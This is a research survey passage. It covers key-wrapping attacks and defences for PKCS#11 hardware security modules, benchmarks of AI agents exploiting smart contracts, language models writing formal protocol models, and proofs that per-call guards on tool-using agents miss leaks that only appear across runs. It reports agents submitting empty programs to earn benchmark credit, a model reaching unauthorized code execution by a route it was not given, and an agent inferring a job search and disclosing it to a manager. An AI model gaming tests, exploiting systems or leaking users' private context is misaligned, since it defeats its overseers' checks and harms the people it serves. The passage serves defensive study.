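In this design, the label contains a number called a level. Ordinary data has level 1, keys that encrypt data have level 2, and wrapping keys have level 3 or higher. A key can wrap only keys of a lower level. Suppose a firm wraps its payroll key, at level 2, under a transport key at level 3. The wrapped key carries the label 2, and the decryption command accepts only label 1, so the device will not decrypt the payroll key as data. If an attacker instead encrypts a chosen key as data, the result has label 1, and the import command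 rejects it.

Authenticated encryption was not enough by itself. Version 2.40 of PKCS#11, which OASIS published in 2015, supported two suitable methods but let the calling program choose the initialisation vector, a value that must be different for every encryption. Both methods generate a stream of bits from the encryption key and this value, then combine the stream with the message by exclusive-or. If the stream is 1010, wrapping the key 0110 gives 1100. Encrypting 1100 with the same initialisation vector produces the same stream and gives back 0110. A caller who reused the value could therefore use encryption to undo wrapping.

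Dax and colleagues had each device build the value by joining its unique serial number to a counter. No two devices could then produce the same value, even if they shared a key, and the method also works on cheap devices that have no random number generator. With a 64-bit counter, a device performing 10 million encryptions a second would take about 60,000 years to repeat a value.

A Tamarin proof establishes three properties for any number of devices and keys. An attacker who can send any permitted command to every device never learns a key. The attacker also cannot plant a key, because every key in use was created on an honest device. Finally, a handle refers to the same key, with the same level, wherever that key goes. With search rules written for this model, Tamarin completed the proof in about four minutes.

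The result assumes that a security officer loads the first shared keys in a safe environment, and that every device that receives them follows the rules and has a unique serial number. It also treats encryption as ideal. Dax and colleagues defended that simplification mathematically, but their argument establishes only a necessary condition for the simplification to be sound. Scerri and Stanley-Oakes had reached a similar conclusion without it in *Analysis of Key Wrapping APIs* (2016). They proposed a secure version of PKCS#11 in which wrapped keys carry authenticated attributes and wrapping keys have no other use.

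Users give up less with this design than with the fixed templates. Oslo could restore its payroll key with all its functions and back up its transport key under a higher-level key. But programs still could not change a key's attributes, import unencrypted keys during normal operation or wrap keys under public keys. The main obstacle was that the design required changes to the standard, so a customer could not adopt it by changing the settings of an existing device.

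### Separate roles for cloud HSMs

Cloud providers now host HSMs that customers operate remotely. A bank with its own device can disable dangerous commands or reserve some tasks for people who are physically present. Cloud customers have less choice, because providers offer a standard interface that must work with every PKCS#11 application. In *A Formally Verified Configuration for Hardware Security Modules in the Cloud*, Focardi and Luccio (2021) therefore looked for a safe configuration that left every command available to applications.

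This configuration gives users different roles instead of restricting commands. Applications log in as normal users and may call any command. Key managers create the wrapping keys, and the security officer marks those keys as trusted. Only a key's owner can change its other attributes, but the owner can let other users work with the key. Applications must not contain the passwords of the key managers or the security officer.

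The configuration has five rules:

1. Every sensitive key must, from its creation, either accept wrapping only under trusted keys or be impossible to wrap.
2. The security officer marks a key as trusted only if a key manager created it for that purpose.
3. A trusted key may wrap and unwrap, but never encrypt or decrypt data.
4. Nobody can wrap a trusted key.
5. The device must generate each trusted key itself.

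The last three rules block attacks seen in the models of PKCS#11: wrapping a secret and then decrypting it (rule 3), copying a trusted key with different attributes (rule 4) and planting a known wrapping key (rule 5).

Focardi and Luccio used Tamarin to prove that an attacker who controls any number of normal users cannot learn a key that these rules protect. The proof covers unlimited users, sessions and keys, and took about a minute and a half on a 2018 laptop. To make the proof manageable, they gave the attacker more power than a real one would have. For example, the attacker automatically obtains every extractable key that lacks the protection in rule 1. Since this attacker cannot learn a protected key, a weaker one cannot either.

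The proof depends on the key managers and the security officer following the rules and keeping their accounts safe. It also covers only secret-key cryptography, although PKCS#11 devices offer public-key commands too. Focardi and Luccio argue that their model includes all the known attacks, but this argument is weaker than a proof for the whole interface.

Applications keep all their commands, but administrators lose some ways of managing keys. They cannot arrange wrapping keys in a hierarchy, because rule 4 forbids wrapping a trusted key. They also cannot import an existing key and make it trusted. To use the same trusted key on several devices, they need a way to copy it outside PKCS#11, and some cloud services provide one. Focardi and Luccio found that Amazon's CloudHSM already supported the required separation between using keys and managing them. For several other providers, the public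 documentation was missing or inconclusive.

The configuration prevents key extraction but not policy bypass, since an attacker who takes over an application can still use its keys. Focardi and Luccio give the example of a certification authority, a company that signs certificates to vouch for the identity of websites. An attacker with temporary access to its HSM could sign false certificates, which the company could later revoke. If the attacker stole the signing key, the company would have to revoke the key, and every genuine certificate signed with it would become invalid.

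### What the standard has adopted

The standard changed more slowly than the research. In *Secure Key Wrap*, a 2015 draft proposal to the standard's committee at OASIS, Graham Steel proposed that wrapped keys carry their attributes in a cryptographically secure way. Focardi and Luccio complained in 2021 that version 3.0 neither mentioned these attacks nor gave guidance on preventing them.

OASIS's *PKCS #11 Specification Version 3.1* (2023) became a standard in July 2023. Earlier that year, a committee member had proposed on the OASIS mailing list that the device choose the initialisation vector when it wraps a key, which would remove the fault in version 2.40. The April 2025 draft of *PKCS #11 Specification Version 3.2* (2025) contains C_UnwrapKeyAuthenticated and a matching command for wrapping. It also contains authenticated wrapping for the two encryption methods that version 2.40 introduced.

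These commands do not by themselves make a device safe. Authenticated encryption protects whatever label accompanies the key, and in the OASIS committee's discussion the label was additional data that the caller could supply. To prevent copies with conflicting roles, the device has to put the key's attributes in the label and enforce them when it imports the key. The draft also keeps the older commands for wrapping, unwrapping and changing attributes, which a caller can still use unless the manufacturer or the configuration prevents it.

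Researchers have also begun to recheck the proofs. In *Strands Rocq*, Busi, Focardi and Luccio (2025) used Coq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical argument, to recheck a proof about a key management interface that Focardi and Luccio had written by hand. This proof was separate from the analysis of the cloud configuration, which was checked with Tamarin. They found and corrected several errors, and also found that some of the original analysis's conditions were unnecessary. Removing those conditions made it possible to prove the safety of a complex configuration that Focardi and Luccio had originally used to illustrate the limits of their method.

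## Whether AI agents can find such sequences: smart contracts and protocol analysis

AI agents might find composite violations more cheaply than human experts, either by searching directly or by writing formal models for a verifier. Most of the evidence on this comes from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Fewer studies test whether language models can write the formal models that verifiers such as Tamarin and ProVerif need.

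### Why smart contracts are a close test

A smart contract does much the same job as a broker. It controls something valuable and carries out a fixed set of calls for people its designer has no reason to trust. A lending contract, for example, may let anyone deposit coins, borrow against them, repay the loan and withdraw the deposit. Users can make these calls in any order and with any arguments, and no employee reviews them first. The policy might be that nobody takes out more than they are owed. Thieves often break such a policy by making valid calls in an order the designer did not foresee.

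A caller can also combine many calls to several contracts in one transaction, which either completes or changes nothing. A thief can therefore try a long sequence without the risk of getting stuck halfway. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) point out in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* that if it works, the loss is often instant and irreversible.

The comparison with HSMs is limited because emptying a contract with valid calls bypasses policy without extracting a key. The results are therefore more relevant to brokers that make payments or change records than to whether an agent could extract a key.

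### SCONE-bench

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published SCONE-bench, a test they built in a joint project of Anthropic and MATS, a research training programme. It contains 405 smart contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. For each one, the agent received the source code, information about balances, and a private copy of the blockchain as it stood at a chosen moment. The agent had an hour to find a flaw and write a script that would leave the agent with more money than it started with, and running the script showed whether it worked.

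Ten models, with eight attempts each, produced working scripts for 207 of the 405 contracts. The simulated thefts were worth $550.1 million.

Descriptions of many of these attacks were already public, and the models might have read them in training. Xiao, Killian and colleagues therefore looked separately at 34 contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of them, worth up to $4.6 million. A year earlier, agents had exploited only 2% of such contracts. The researchers prefer to measure progress in dollars, but two contracts accounted for 92% of the value, so the number of contracts exploited is a steadier measure of skill.

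Every contract in the benchmark had a known flaw. To test agents on contracts with no known flaws, Xiao, Killian and colleagues chose 2,849 recent contracts from about 9.4 million on one blockchain, all with public source code, recent trading and at least $1,000 available on exchanges. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each made one attempt per contract, and both found two previously unknown flaws, worth $3,694 in total.

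The GPT-5 scan cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, which left an average profit of $109 per flaw. Nobody knows how many flaws the agents missed. A real attacker exploited one of the two flaws four days after the agents had discovered it.

### Newer models and a contrary result

In May 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had made available only through a restricted programme. The test, described in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026), used 12 attacks on smart contracts that had become public after 1 January 2026, the latest cut-off of any model tested. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12 contracts, with eight attempts at each. It took $35 million in simulated funds, about 75% more than the next best model. Twelve cases are a small sample, but the model is unlikely to have succeeded by remembering the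 attacks.

Peng, Wu and Zhou had reported much weaker results in March. They started from EVMbench, a benchmark that OpenAI and two partners had released the month before, in which the best agent detected 45.6% of flaws and exploited 72.2% of a selected subset. Most of those flaws came from audit reports that the models could have seen in training. (The audit firm OpenZeppelin (2026) also found that at least four flaws labelled "high severity" in the dataset were not exploitable in practice.) Peng, Wu and Zhou therefore collected 22 real attacks from after mid-February 2026, when the models they tested were already finished or about to be released. The best agent detected 65% of the flaws, but when five agents each tried to exploit all 22 contracts, none of the 110 attempts succeeded.

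The set-up probably explains part of the difference from SCONE-bench, where agents had eight attempts and started with a million units of the blockchain's currency. In the test by Peng, Wu and Zhou, agents had to prepare the coins for the attack themselves, without hints. Mythos Preview was also a later and stronger model, but nobody has published its score on the same 22 attacks, so it is unclear how much of the gap it would close. A result of zero from early 2026 is weak evidence about what agents can do now.

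### CyberChainBench and longer sequences

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CyberChainBench*, separated finding a flaw from using it. Their benchmark covers 541 real attacks on nine blockchains and has three tasks:

- In the detection task, the agent has to name both the type of flaw and the function that contains it. The best agent did so in 37.5% of cases.
- In the exploitation task, the agent is told the type and the function and has to write a working attack. Its score is its profit as a share of the real attacker's, up to 100%. The best average was 43.7%, over 200 cases.
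- In the patching task, the agent has to change the contract so that the attack fails and earlier legitimate transactions still work. The best result was 23.4%, over 94 cases.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 achieved all three of these scores, at a cost of $2.39 per exploitation case.

The patches resemble the restrictions on PKCS#11, which often made a device safer by disabling something its users needed. Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked the attack in 98.9% of cases, but only 1.1% of its patches left the contract usable. An agent asked to repair a broker could make the same mistake, and a test that only replayed the attack would not detect it.

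Huang and colleagues also had a language model sort the cases by the complexity of the original attack. They describe 42% as easy, with a single-step attack, and 47% as medium, with several steps. The remaining 11% are hard and involve chains of calls across different financial services. The exploitation scores for each group, in percent, were:

| Model | Single step | Several steps | Chains across services |
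|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24.7 | 14.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.0 | 47.6 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 39.8 | 50.5 | 33.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.1 | 42.7 | 13.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.8 | 46.3 | 25.9 |

GPT-5.2 did worse as attacks grew longer and took nothing in the hardest group. The newer models did at least as well on multi-step attacks as on single-step ones, and the largest recent gains were in the hardest group. That group is small, so its scores are rough. Even so, an operator should not assume that an agent can't reach a forbidden result just because it takes several calls.

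These scores measure how well an agent builds a sequence once it knows where the flaw is. Detecting flaws did become harder with complexity. GPT-5.5 identified 43.2% of the flaws in the easy group and 27.9% in the hard one.

### How many cases are composite violations

None of these benchmarks has a separate count of composite violations. A composite violation takes more than one step, so at most 58% of the cases in CyberChainBench could qualify. The true share is probably well below that, because an attack with several steps may still depend on an ordinary coding bug.

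The causes give a better indication. Huang and colleagues attribute 18% of the cases to faulty access control and 17% to missing checks on the caller's input. Most of these are coding bugs, because the contract omits a check its designer would have wanted. Another 9% involve reentrancy, in which a contract hands control to another program before it finishes updating its own records. This is also a coding bug, but it causes harm only when calls arrive in a certain order.

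Price manipulation, at 23%, is the closest match to the HSM cases. The contract relies on a market price that a caller can briefly distort. Anyone may make a trade that moves the price and use the contract at the current price, but a caller who does both can take other people's money. Every call can meet its specification, as in the attacks on the Visa module.

The largest group, at 32%, is accounting errors, where the contract's own arithmetic or record-keeping is wrong. Most of these seem to be coding bugs, but Huang and colleagues include broken business rules in the category, and some of those may be design faults. Coding bugs and design faults are often hard to distinguish in smart contracts, because many contracts have no specification apart from the code.

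Both new flaws that agents found in the scan of 2,849 contracts were coding bugs. In one contract, the developers left out a keyword that would have stopped a reward calculator from changing balances. The other contract did not check whether whoever withdrew certain fees was entitled to them. The scan is good evidence that agents can find unknown bugs cheaply, but it does not show that they can find unknown composite violations.

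An example in *EvoPoC* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows why the second task may be harder. The flaw was in how one contract handled fees, but an attacker could profit from it only through a separate exchange contract. Liang and colleagues gave GPT-5 the code five times. It recognized the flaw every time and explained its cause three times, but never worked out how to profit from it.

They then supplied general knowledge about how such contracts work, how they fail and which kinds of action attackers combine. With this help, GPT-5 devised a strategy in all five runs and produced a working attack in four. The model had trouble connecting the parts, and a reference collection of known parts largely removed that difficulty.

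The full EvoPoC system reproduced 85 of 88 historical attacks. It succeeded about five times as often as ItyFuzz, a conventional program that searches by trying many generated calls, and about twice as often as a newer program of the same kind. It also found 21 new flaws, and developers confirmed or repaired 16 of them. Liang and colleagues kept the test cases out of the system's reference collection, but the underlying language model may have seen some of them in training.

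A search can also miss a composite violation because of how it selects code to examine. *Price is Only the Symptom* (2026) describes GPTScan, a tool that uses function names and keywords to choose which functions to pass to a language model. In one case no function matched, so the model never received the flawed code. This weakness resembles that of a per-call check.

Tests on ordinary software provide some further evidence that agents find routes nobody has shown them. In ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 repaired flaws in widely used programs, an agent receives a known flaw and has to use it to run unauthorized code. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview did this in 157 tasks. In another 69, it ran unauthorized code without using the flaw it had received. These flaws are coding bugs, but a broker's designer who reviews only the routes someone has thought of can also miss routes that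 an agent would find.

### What helped the agents

Smart contracts suit AI agents unusually well because their code is often public. In CyberChainBench, 79% of the contracts had published source code. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026) argues that agents have made this openness, which was meant to help auditors, useful to attackers. It cites the security firm Halborn, which reported signs that someone had used a language model in the 2025 theft of more than $120 million from the exchange Balancer.

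The agents could also practise on a private copy of the blockchain, where a failed attempt cost no real money and alerted nobody. Huang and colleagues observed that agents often spent many steps without making a profit. Once a small test transaction worked, the agents enlarged the attack to take nearly everything within a few more steps.

Finally, the agents had a clear measure of success. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* reports that agents did best at exploitation, where they could keep trying until the funds were gone. When they had to list every flaw in a program, they sometimes stopped after finding one. But a measure has to match the real goal. An early version of CyberChainBench gave partial credit for any attack program that compiled, and agents earned this credit by submitting empty programs.

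An agent behind a broker may have none of these advantages. It may know only the names and descriptions of the permitted calls, and every failed attempt may appear in a log. But if an operator publishes the broker's code and provides a test environment, an attacker's agent can practise there first. The operator's agent can use the same environment to look for flaws before an attacker does.

The agents in these tests also had instructions to find an attack, so the tests don't show whether an agent would find one unprompted while doing other work.

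### Whether the agents remembered the attacks

Much of this evidence concerns publicly described attacks, some with working code. A model that has memorized such a description may appear to be searching for an attack when it is only repeating one. CyberChainBench provides some support for this objection. Claude Opus 4.7 detected 36.3% of the flaws from before 2025 but only 20.9% of those from 2025 on.

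Its exploitation score fell by less, from 44.9% to 38.8%. Huang and colleagues suggest that a public report helps a model name a flaw more than it helps the model write a new attack program. These figures could understate the effect of memory, because Huang and colleagues treat every attack from 2025 on as later than the models' training data. Cheng and colleagues used a cutoff as late as January 2026 to be sure of this for a group of models that included Opus 4.7.

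The best test of the objection is in *Beyond Copying*. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 203 public cases and changed what a caller must do to reach the flaw, for example by requiring the caller to register first or open a withdrawal period. They checked that ordinary users could still use the contract, that an adapted attack still worked, and that the original attack now failed, so an agent could not succeed by repeating the published sequence.

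They then tested six models on 61 of the cases. With two such changes combined, four models exploited more contracts than before and two exploited fewer. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the best of the six, went from 59.0% to 68.9%, and Qwen3.8-Max went from 44.3% to 55.7%. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, so the changes did not clearly make the contracts easier or harder to exploit. If the models had relied on memorizing exact sequences, their scores should have dropped sharply.

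In a second experiment, Peng, Huang and colleagues gave two of the models a published answer to each case. This raised the exploitation rate by 33.6 percentage points on the original contracts, but by only 9.8 points on the contracts with combined changes. The agents still succeeded in 72.1% of those cases. In about two-thirds of the successful attacks on changed contracts, they had altered the calls or inputs rather than only adding a simple preparatory step.

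This is strong evidence that agents can work out new sequences of calls, but weaker evidence that they can discover a flaw without prior knowledge of it, because the underlying flaw stayed the same and the agents had internet access. The scan of 2,849 contracts and the 12 attacks from 2026 are better evidence of this second ability. Memory therefore explains some of the scores on older cases, but it cannot explain the results as a whole.

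### Language models that write formal models

In the work on HSMs and PKCS#11, a verifier searched for attack sequences, but the experts who could write the model were scarce. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026) notes that verifying a large protocol can take months. If a language model could turn a written specification into a formal model, a broker's designer could check every new version of the interface.

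Early results were poor. *CrypFormBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 700 formal descriptions of cryptographic schemes, written in the languages of seven verifiers. The models could often explain a description or fill in a missing part, but they did much worse when they had to write a complete description, translate one for another verifier or repair one. Claude 3.5 had the highest overall score, 48.7 out of 100. The paper appeared in July 2026, but Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, another of the nine, date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

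A more recent test produced better results. In *MASTA*, Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2026) had agents turn written descriptions of ten security protocols into complete models for Tamarin. They also wrote 139 variants of the descriptions, 101 with harmless changes and 38 with a security flaw. In their own system, one agent writes the protocol's rules, another writes the security properties, and a third reads Tamarin's results and decides which of the other two should act next.

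They compared this system, which uses the language model Qwen 3.5-plus, with three general coding agents. Each score runs from 0 to 1:

| System | Protocol steps match | Security properties match | Tamarin's verdicts match | Planted flaws detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASTA (Qwen 3.5-plus) | 0.829 | 0.699 | 0.567 | 1.000 |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 0.615 | 0.586 | 0.534 | 0.961 |
| OpenCode (Qwen 3.5-plus) | 0.762 | 0.430 | 0.526 | 0.866 |
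| Claude Code (Opus 4.7) | 0.724 | 0.643 | 0.594 | 0.753 |

The first three columns compare the agents' models with models that experts had checked. A system was counted as detecting a planted flaw if Tamarin reported that at least one of the relevant security properties failed. MASTA detected all 38 planted flaws, and its runs took 21 minutes on average.

That perfect score is less reassuring beside the other three. Tamarin's results on MASTA's models often differed from its results on the experts' models, or came from suspiciously short proofs. If an agent's modelling mistake causes a security property to fail, the failure may be counted as a detected flaw. A model that leaves out part of the protocol is more dangerous for a designer, because Tamarin may then prove a property that the real system lacks. Youn and colleagues saw a similar failure in 2005, when a shortcut in their model of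 the CCA hid a known attack.

Feedback from the verifier was essential. In a test on five of the protocols, Xiao, Deng and colleagues removed the agent that read Tamarin's results and assigned corrections. The system then detected no flaws, and its scores for security properties and for matching verdicts also fell to zero.

The ten protocols were also fairly easy for Tamarin, because Xiao, Deng and colleagues kept only those it could verify without help within ten minutes. Künnemann, by contrast, had to guide it through PKCS#11. Some of the protocols and the experts' solutions to them may have been in the models' training data.

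People can check an agent's work more easily before it becomes formal code. *Confidence-Guided Protocol IR for LLM-Aided Security Protocol Modeling* (2026) proposes an intermediate description in which people can inspect and correct the decisions a language model made while reading the specification. A broker's operator could use this step to confirm that the formal model includes every permitted call and the right policy.

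Language models can also suggest attacks without a verifier. In *LAPRAD* (2025), a researcher gave a language model an example of an attack on the domain name system, which translates internet names into addresses, and asked for similar ideas. A second model prepared the files for testing each idea, and the researcher ran the tests. The method produced three new variants of a known attack and rediscovered two attacks that were not in the training data. This is closer to how Anderson and Clulow worked, starting from a known flaw and looking for similar ones.

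No agent in these studies sent commands to an HSM, a PKCS#11 token or any other live key device. The nearest case is AgentSCA. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes it as the first use of a language-model agent in physical side-channel analysis, which recovers secrets from signals that a device gives off. That agent wrote and refined scripts for probing hardware, which is a different skill from finding a harmful sequence of permitted commands.

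A direct test should not be hard to build. Software versions of PKCS#11 devices can serve as a safe simulator, and success is easy to measure because the agent either learns a sensitive key or does not. The main difficulty would be that an agent could recall the standard attacks, which have been public for more than 20 years, instead of finding them itself. The test would therefore need command sets altered so that the published sequences fail but others work, similar to the altered contracts of Peng, Huang and colleagues.

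## Tool-using agents and the limits of checking each call

The agents in the smart contract tests were told to attack. Most agents behind a broker will instead do routine work, under a guard that approves or refuses each call separately. Pandey and colleagues, who formally defined composite violations for agents, also proved that such a guard must miss some of these violations entirely unless it raises false alarms. This is true even if the guard remembers everything the agent has done in the current run.

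### A scheduling assistant

In their example, a user asks an assistant to "find a time for a team meeting next week". The user lets the assistant tell the team which slots are free or busy, but not why a slot is busy. The assistant makes three calls. It collects the calendar entries, aggregates them into a list of free slots and reports a proposal to the team.

Suppose the assistant offers slot 10 when one of the user's busy slots holds an ordinary meeting, but slot 11 when it holds a confidential interview, even though the same slots are free in both cases. A colleague who has noticed this pattern can tell from the offer whether the user has an interview.

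The assistant may have no bad intent. It might be leaving a longer break after interviews or choosing arbitrarily between equally good slots, though an instruction planted by an attacker could have the same effect. Either way, every call is permitted, because the assistant is allowed to read the calendar and offer any free slot. The fault is that the slot it offers depends on the reason for the appointment, and one run can't show this because it contains only one reason.

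### Policies about one run and policies about several

Many composite violations can be detected from a single run. If an agent reads a salary spreadsheet and later emails a summary to a distribution list, a guard that has logged the first call can block the email. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a similar rule, that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. The record of one run, or trace, is enough to check whether that run obeyed the rule. Clarkson and Schneider call such a policy a trace property. It permits some traces and forbids the rest, and a system satisfies it if all the system's traces are permitted.

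A hyperproperty permits or forbids whole sets of traces. One example is a limit of one second on the mean response time over all runs. A slow run does not break this policy if enough other runs are fast, so we can't judge a run by itself. Another example is noninterference, which requires that commands from users with a high clearance have no effect on what users with a low clearance observe. Checking this requires knowing what the low-clearance users would have observed without those commands, which means looking at a different run.

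Restricting a system can never break a trace property, but it can break some hyperproperties. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing unpredictably among the three. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. If a programmer removes the first two choices, the system always outputs the secret.

Pandey and colleagues divide the policy for an agent into five rules:

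- *Intent*: the agent's actions stay within the user's task.
- *Provenance*: its outputs do not draw on untrusted or off-limits sources in forbidden ways.
- *Consent*: its disclosures stay within what the user agreed to, both singly and in total.
- *Delegation*: it uses delegated authority only after a fresh check that the authority still applies.
- *Purpose*: what it discloses depends only on information that its purpose allows it to use.

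A guard with a good enough record can judge intent, consent, delegation and most questions of provenance from one run. Purpose is a hyperproperty:

C = { S : ∀ t, t′ ∈ S, low(t) = low(t′) ∧ D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)) ⇒ α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)) }

S is the set of traces an agent can produce, and t and t′ are any two of them. For a trace t, low(t) is the declared purpose and other non-sensitive inputs, and hi(t) is the private context the agent may read. D selects the part of that context that disclosures may depend on. What the agent discloses is obs(t), and α keeps only the features that matter to the policy, such as the slots offered, any reason given and the recipient.

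The rule requires an agent to disclose the same thing in any two runs that have the same ordinary inputs and the same permitted view of the private context. The two scheduling runs start from the same request and have the same free slots, but the assistant offers slot 10 in one and slot 11 in the other, so an agent that can produce both violates the rule. A violation always consists of two runs, so removing behaviours from an agent cannot create a violation.

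Someone has to choose D and α for each task, which can take a lot of judgment. The choice also determines whether the difficulty arises. If the other rules leave the assistant no freedom, for example because it must always offer the earliest free slot, a guard can check a single run against that requirement.

### Why one run is not enough

A guard that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm about the purpose rule detects no violations. The proof has three steps.

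1. Take any trace *t* and imagine an agent that can produce only *t*. The only comparison to make is between *t* and itself. A disclosure is always equal to itself, so this agent obeys the rule.
2. If the guard flagged *t*, it would raise a false alarm about that agent. The guard never raises false alarms, so it cannot flag *t*.
3. Since *t* could be any trace, the guard cannot flag anything, and it misses every violation.

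In the example, an assistant leaks nothing if it offers the same slot, whether 10 or 11, regardless of the user's reasons. A guard that rejects either offer will therefore sometimes reject one from a harmless assistant.

The proof holds however the guard reaches its decisions, so putting a more capable language model in the guard does not help. The run does not contain the evidence the model would need.

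The argument is short because it assumes such a high standard for the guard. Real guards do raise false alarms, and the theorem does not establish how many an operator would have to accept. Pandey and colleagues expect the number to be high, because a guard that tracked every influence of private context on the agent's choices would reject nearly every disclosure made after the agent had read that context. But they did not measure the number on realistic work, and the theorem's practical importance depends on it.

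Language models also choose partly at random. An assistant that picks at random between slots 10 and 11 violates the formula as written, even though its choice reveals nothing. For such agents, Pandey and colleagues instead require the disclosure to be statistically independent of the private reasons, given the same ordinary inputs and the same permitted view.

One run cannot settle that either, because a harmless agent and a leaky one could both have produced it. Many runs give only statistical evidence, and no finite number is enough for every possible agent. If an assistant offered slot 11 in 51% of weeks with an interview and 50% of weeks without one, an auditor would need tens of thousands of runs to detect the difference.

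### Detecting or preventing the leak

The theorem leaves an operator three ways to detect such leaks:

- Accept false alarms and have people review them.
- Audit the agent offline, by repeating a request with different private reasons and comparing the results.
- Run a monitor that compares runs while the agent is in use.

An offline audit covers only the model and tasks the auditor tried, so a new model needs a new audit. A live monitor needs two runs that are identical except for the private reason. Such a pair will rarely occur in real calendars, so the monitor would usually have to create the second run itself.

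Prevention works by changing what the agent reads. If the assistant writes its proposal from a list of free and busy slots without reasons, the reasons can't affect the proposal. According to Pandey and colleagues, this requires an extra execution and loses whatever the private context would have contributed. For example, the assistant could no longer offer to move a routine meeting while leaving an interview in place. The separation also has to be complete, because an assistant that learned about the interview from an email could still let it affect the proposal.

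### What six existing guards could cover

Pandey and colleagues divided violations of the five rules into eight classes and estimated how many of these classes six existing mechanisms could detect. They read the published designs rather than running the mechanisms, credited each with the most it could plausibly observe, and worked out the coverage on small formal models.

| Guard | What it examines | Classes covered, out of 8 |
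|---|---|---|
| Approval of each tool call | The current call, shown to a person | 0 |
| Task Shield | Whether each call serves the user's task | 1 |
| RTBAS | Labels on data, and which data depend on which | 3 |
| CaMeL | The flow of data and control, and what each value may be used for | 5 |
| Fides | Labels for secrecy and trustworthiness | 7 |
| SAFEFLOW | Labels and the origin of data | 7 |

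None of the six compares two runs with the same purpose, so none covers the scheduling leak. This is the most reliable result in the table because, although a bug could make a real guard worse than its design, no implementation could detect that leak without comparing runs or raising false alarms. Fides's developers acknowledge that it does not stop information from leaking through an agent's choices.

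The other figures depend more on interpretation. The seven classes counted for Fides and SAFEFLOW include one that they cover only by refusing some harmless runs. The zero for human approval seems harsh, since a person shown an email addressed to a stranger can refuse to send it.

Pandey and colleagues ran one guard of their own, in a scheduling workflow built with LangGraph, a widely used framework for agents. The guard checked tool permissions, purpose labels, the origin of data and consent for each action. It approved all three steps in both versions of the week, but a program that compared the two runs flagged the difference. They do not regard this as a vulnerability in LangGraph, because any guard that checked each step separately would also have approved them.

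### Models that judge steps and pairs of runs

Pandey and colleagues next tested language models as guards. They gave nine models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ten variants of the scheduling leak, three times each. The models first judged each step separately. Eight blocked nothing in their 30 trials. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked a step in three trials, but it also did so in one of 30 harmless trials, so its blocks probably reflected general caution rather than detection of the leak.

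All nine models blocked an obvious violation, in which the agent forwarded information to an outsider, in all 30 trials, so they were not approving everything. When the same models received both runs of the scheduling leak together, eight flagged it every time, but Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in only 17 of 30 trials. Having the necessary evidence therefore did not guarantee that a model would detect the leak.

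This result illustrates the theorem more than it tests it, because the separate steps contained no evidence of a leak. A better test of the paired method would also count false alarms on harmless pairs. Pandey and colleagues do not report that number.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, tested as a working agent, never leaked the hidden reason in 80 scheduling runs that kept the free and busy slots the same and changed only that reason. With 80 runs, the true leak rate could still be as high as 3.7% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

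An early analysis of those runs reported a statistically significant leak. When Pandey and colleagues read the raw outputs, they found that the agent had offered the same slots in both conditions. The program that extracted features from the text had counted a word that happened to vary. An auditor who compares runs therefore needs to choose α well, or harmless differences in wording will look like leaks.

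### Disclosures that add up

Some disclosures are acceptable individually but together exceed what the user consented to. A guard can detect this within a single run if it keeps count of the disclosures, as banks had to do with failed PIN checks.

Pandey and colleagues tested such a guard on a calendar task, running the open-weight model Qwen3-30B 60 times under each of three conditions. The model exceeded the user's consent in 22 runs with no guard and in 20 with a guard that checked each action against the declared purpose, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It never did so with a cumulative guard, which refused any action that would take the total disclosure past the agreed limit. The cumulative guard also blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs.

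A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit under any of the three conditions. Whether a gap in a guard leads to harm therefore depends on the model, and an operator who changes models may lose protection that came from the old model's behavior rather than from a guard.

All of these tasks were small and synthetic. Pandey and colleagues checked their solver for errors against an exhaustive search of small models, but this doesn't show that the models resemble a real office. The experiments with working agents covered few models and tasks. These limits don't affect the theorem, but because of them nobody yet knows how often such violations occur in practice.

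*PlanTwin* (2026), a design for agents that do part of their planning in the cloud, includes a simple rule for keeping count. For each object *o*, such as a customer record, the gatekeeper adds up the information newly disclosed at each turn *t*:

B(o) = Σ Δₜ(o)

It blocks any release that would take B(o) above a limit, τ(o). Each field's weight reflects how much it helps identify the object. Suppose the limit for a customer record is 10, and the weights are 2 for the city, 4 for the employer and 5 for the date of birth. The agent may release the city and the employer, which total 6, but not the date of birth as well, because the total would be 11.

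*PlanTwin* presents this as a practical rule, not a full guarantee. The rule's weakness is that information does not always add up field by field. In the class average example, neither answer contained the late pupil's mark, so a count of disclosed marks would have stayed at zero.

*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an office example. An agent preparing an expense report finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card for a recruiter at a competitor and a web search about non-compete clauses. It concludes that the user may be looking for another job and includes this in the report to the user's manager. No single item reveals the possible job search, and the expense report doesn't need to mention it.

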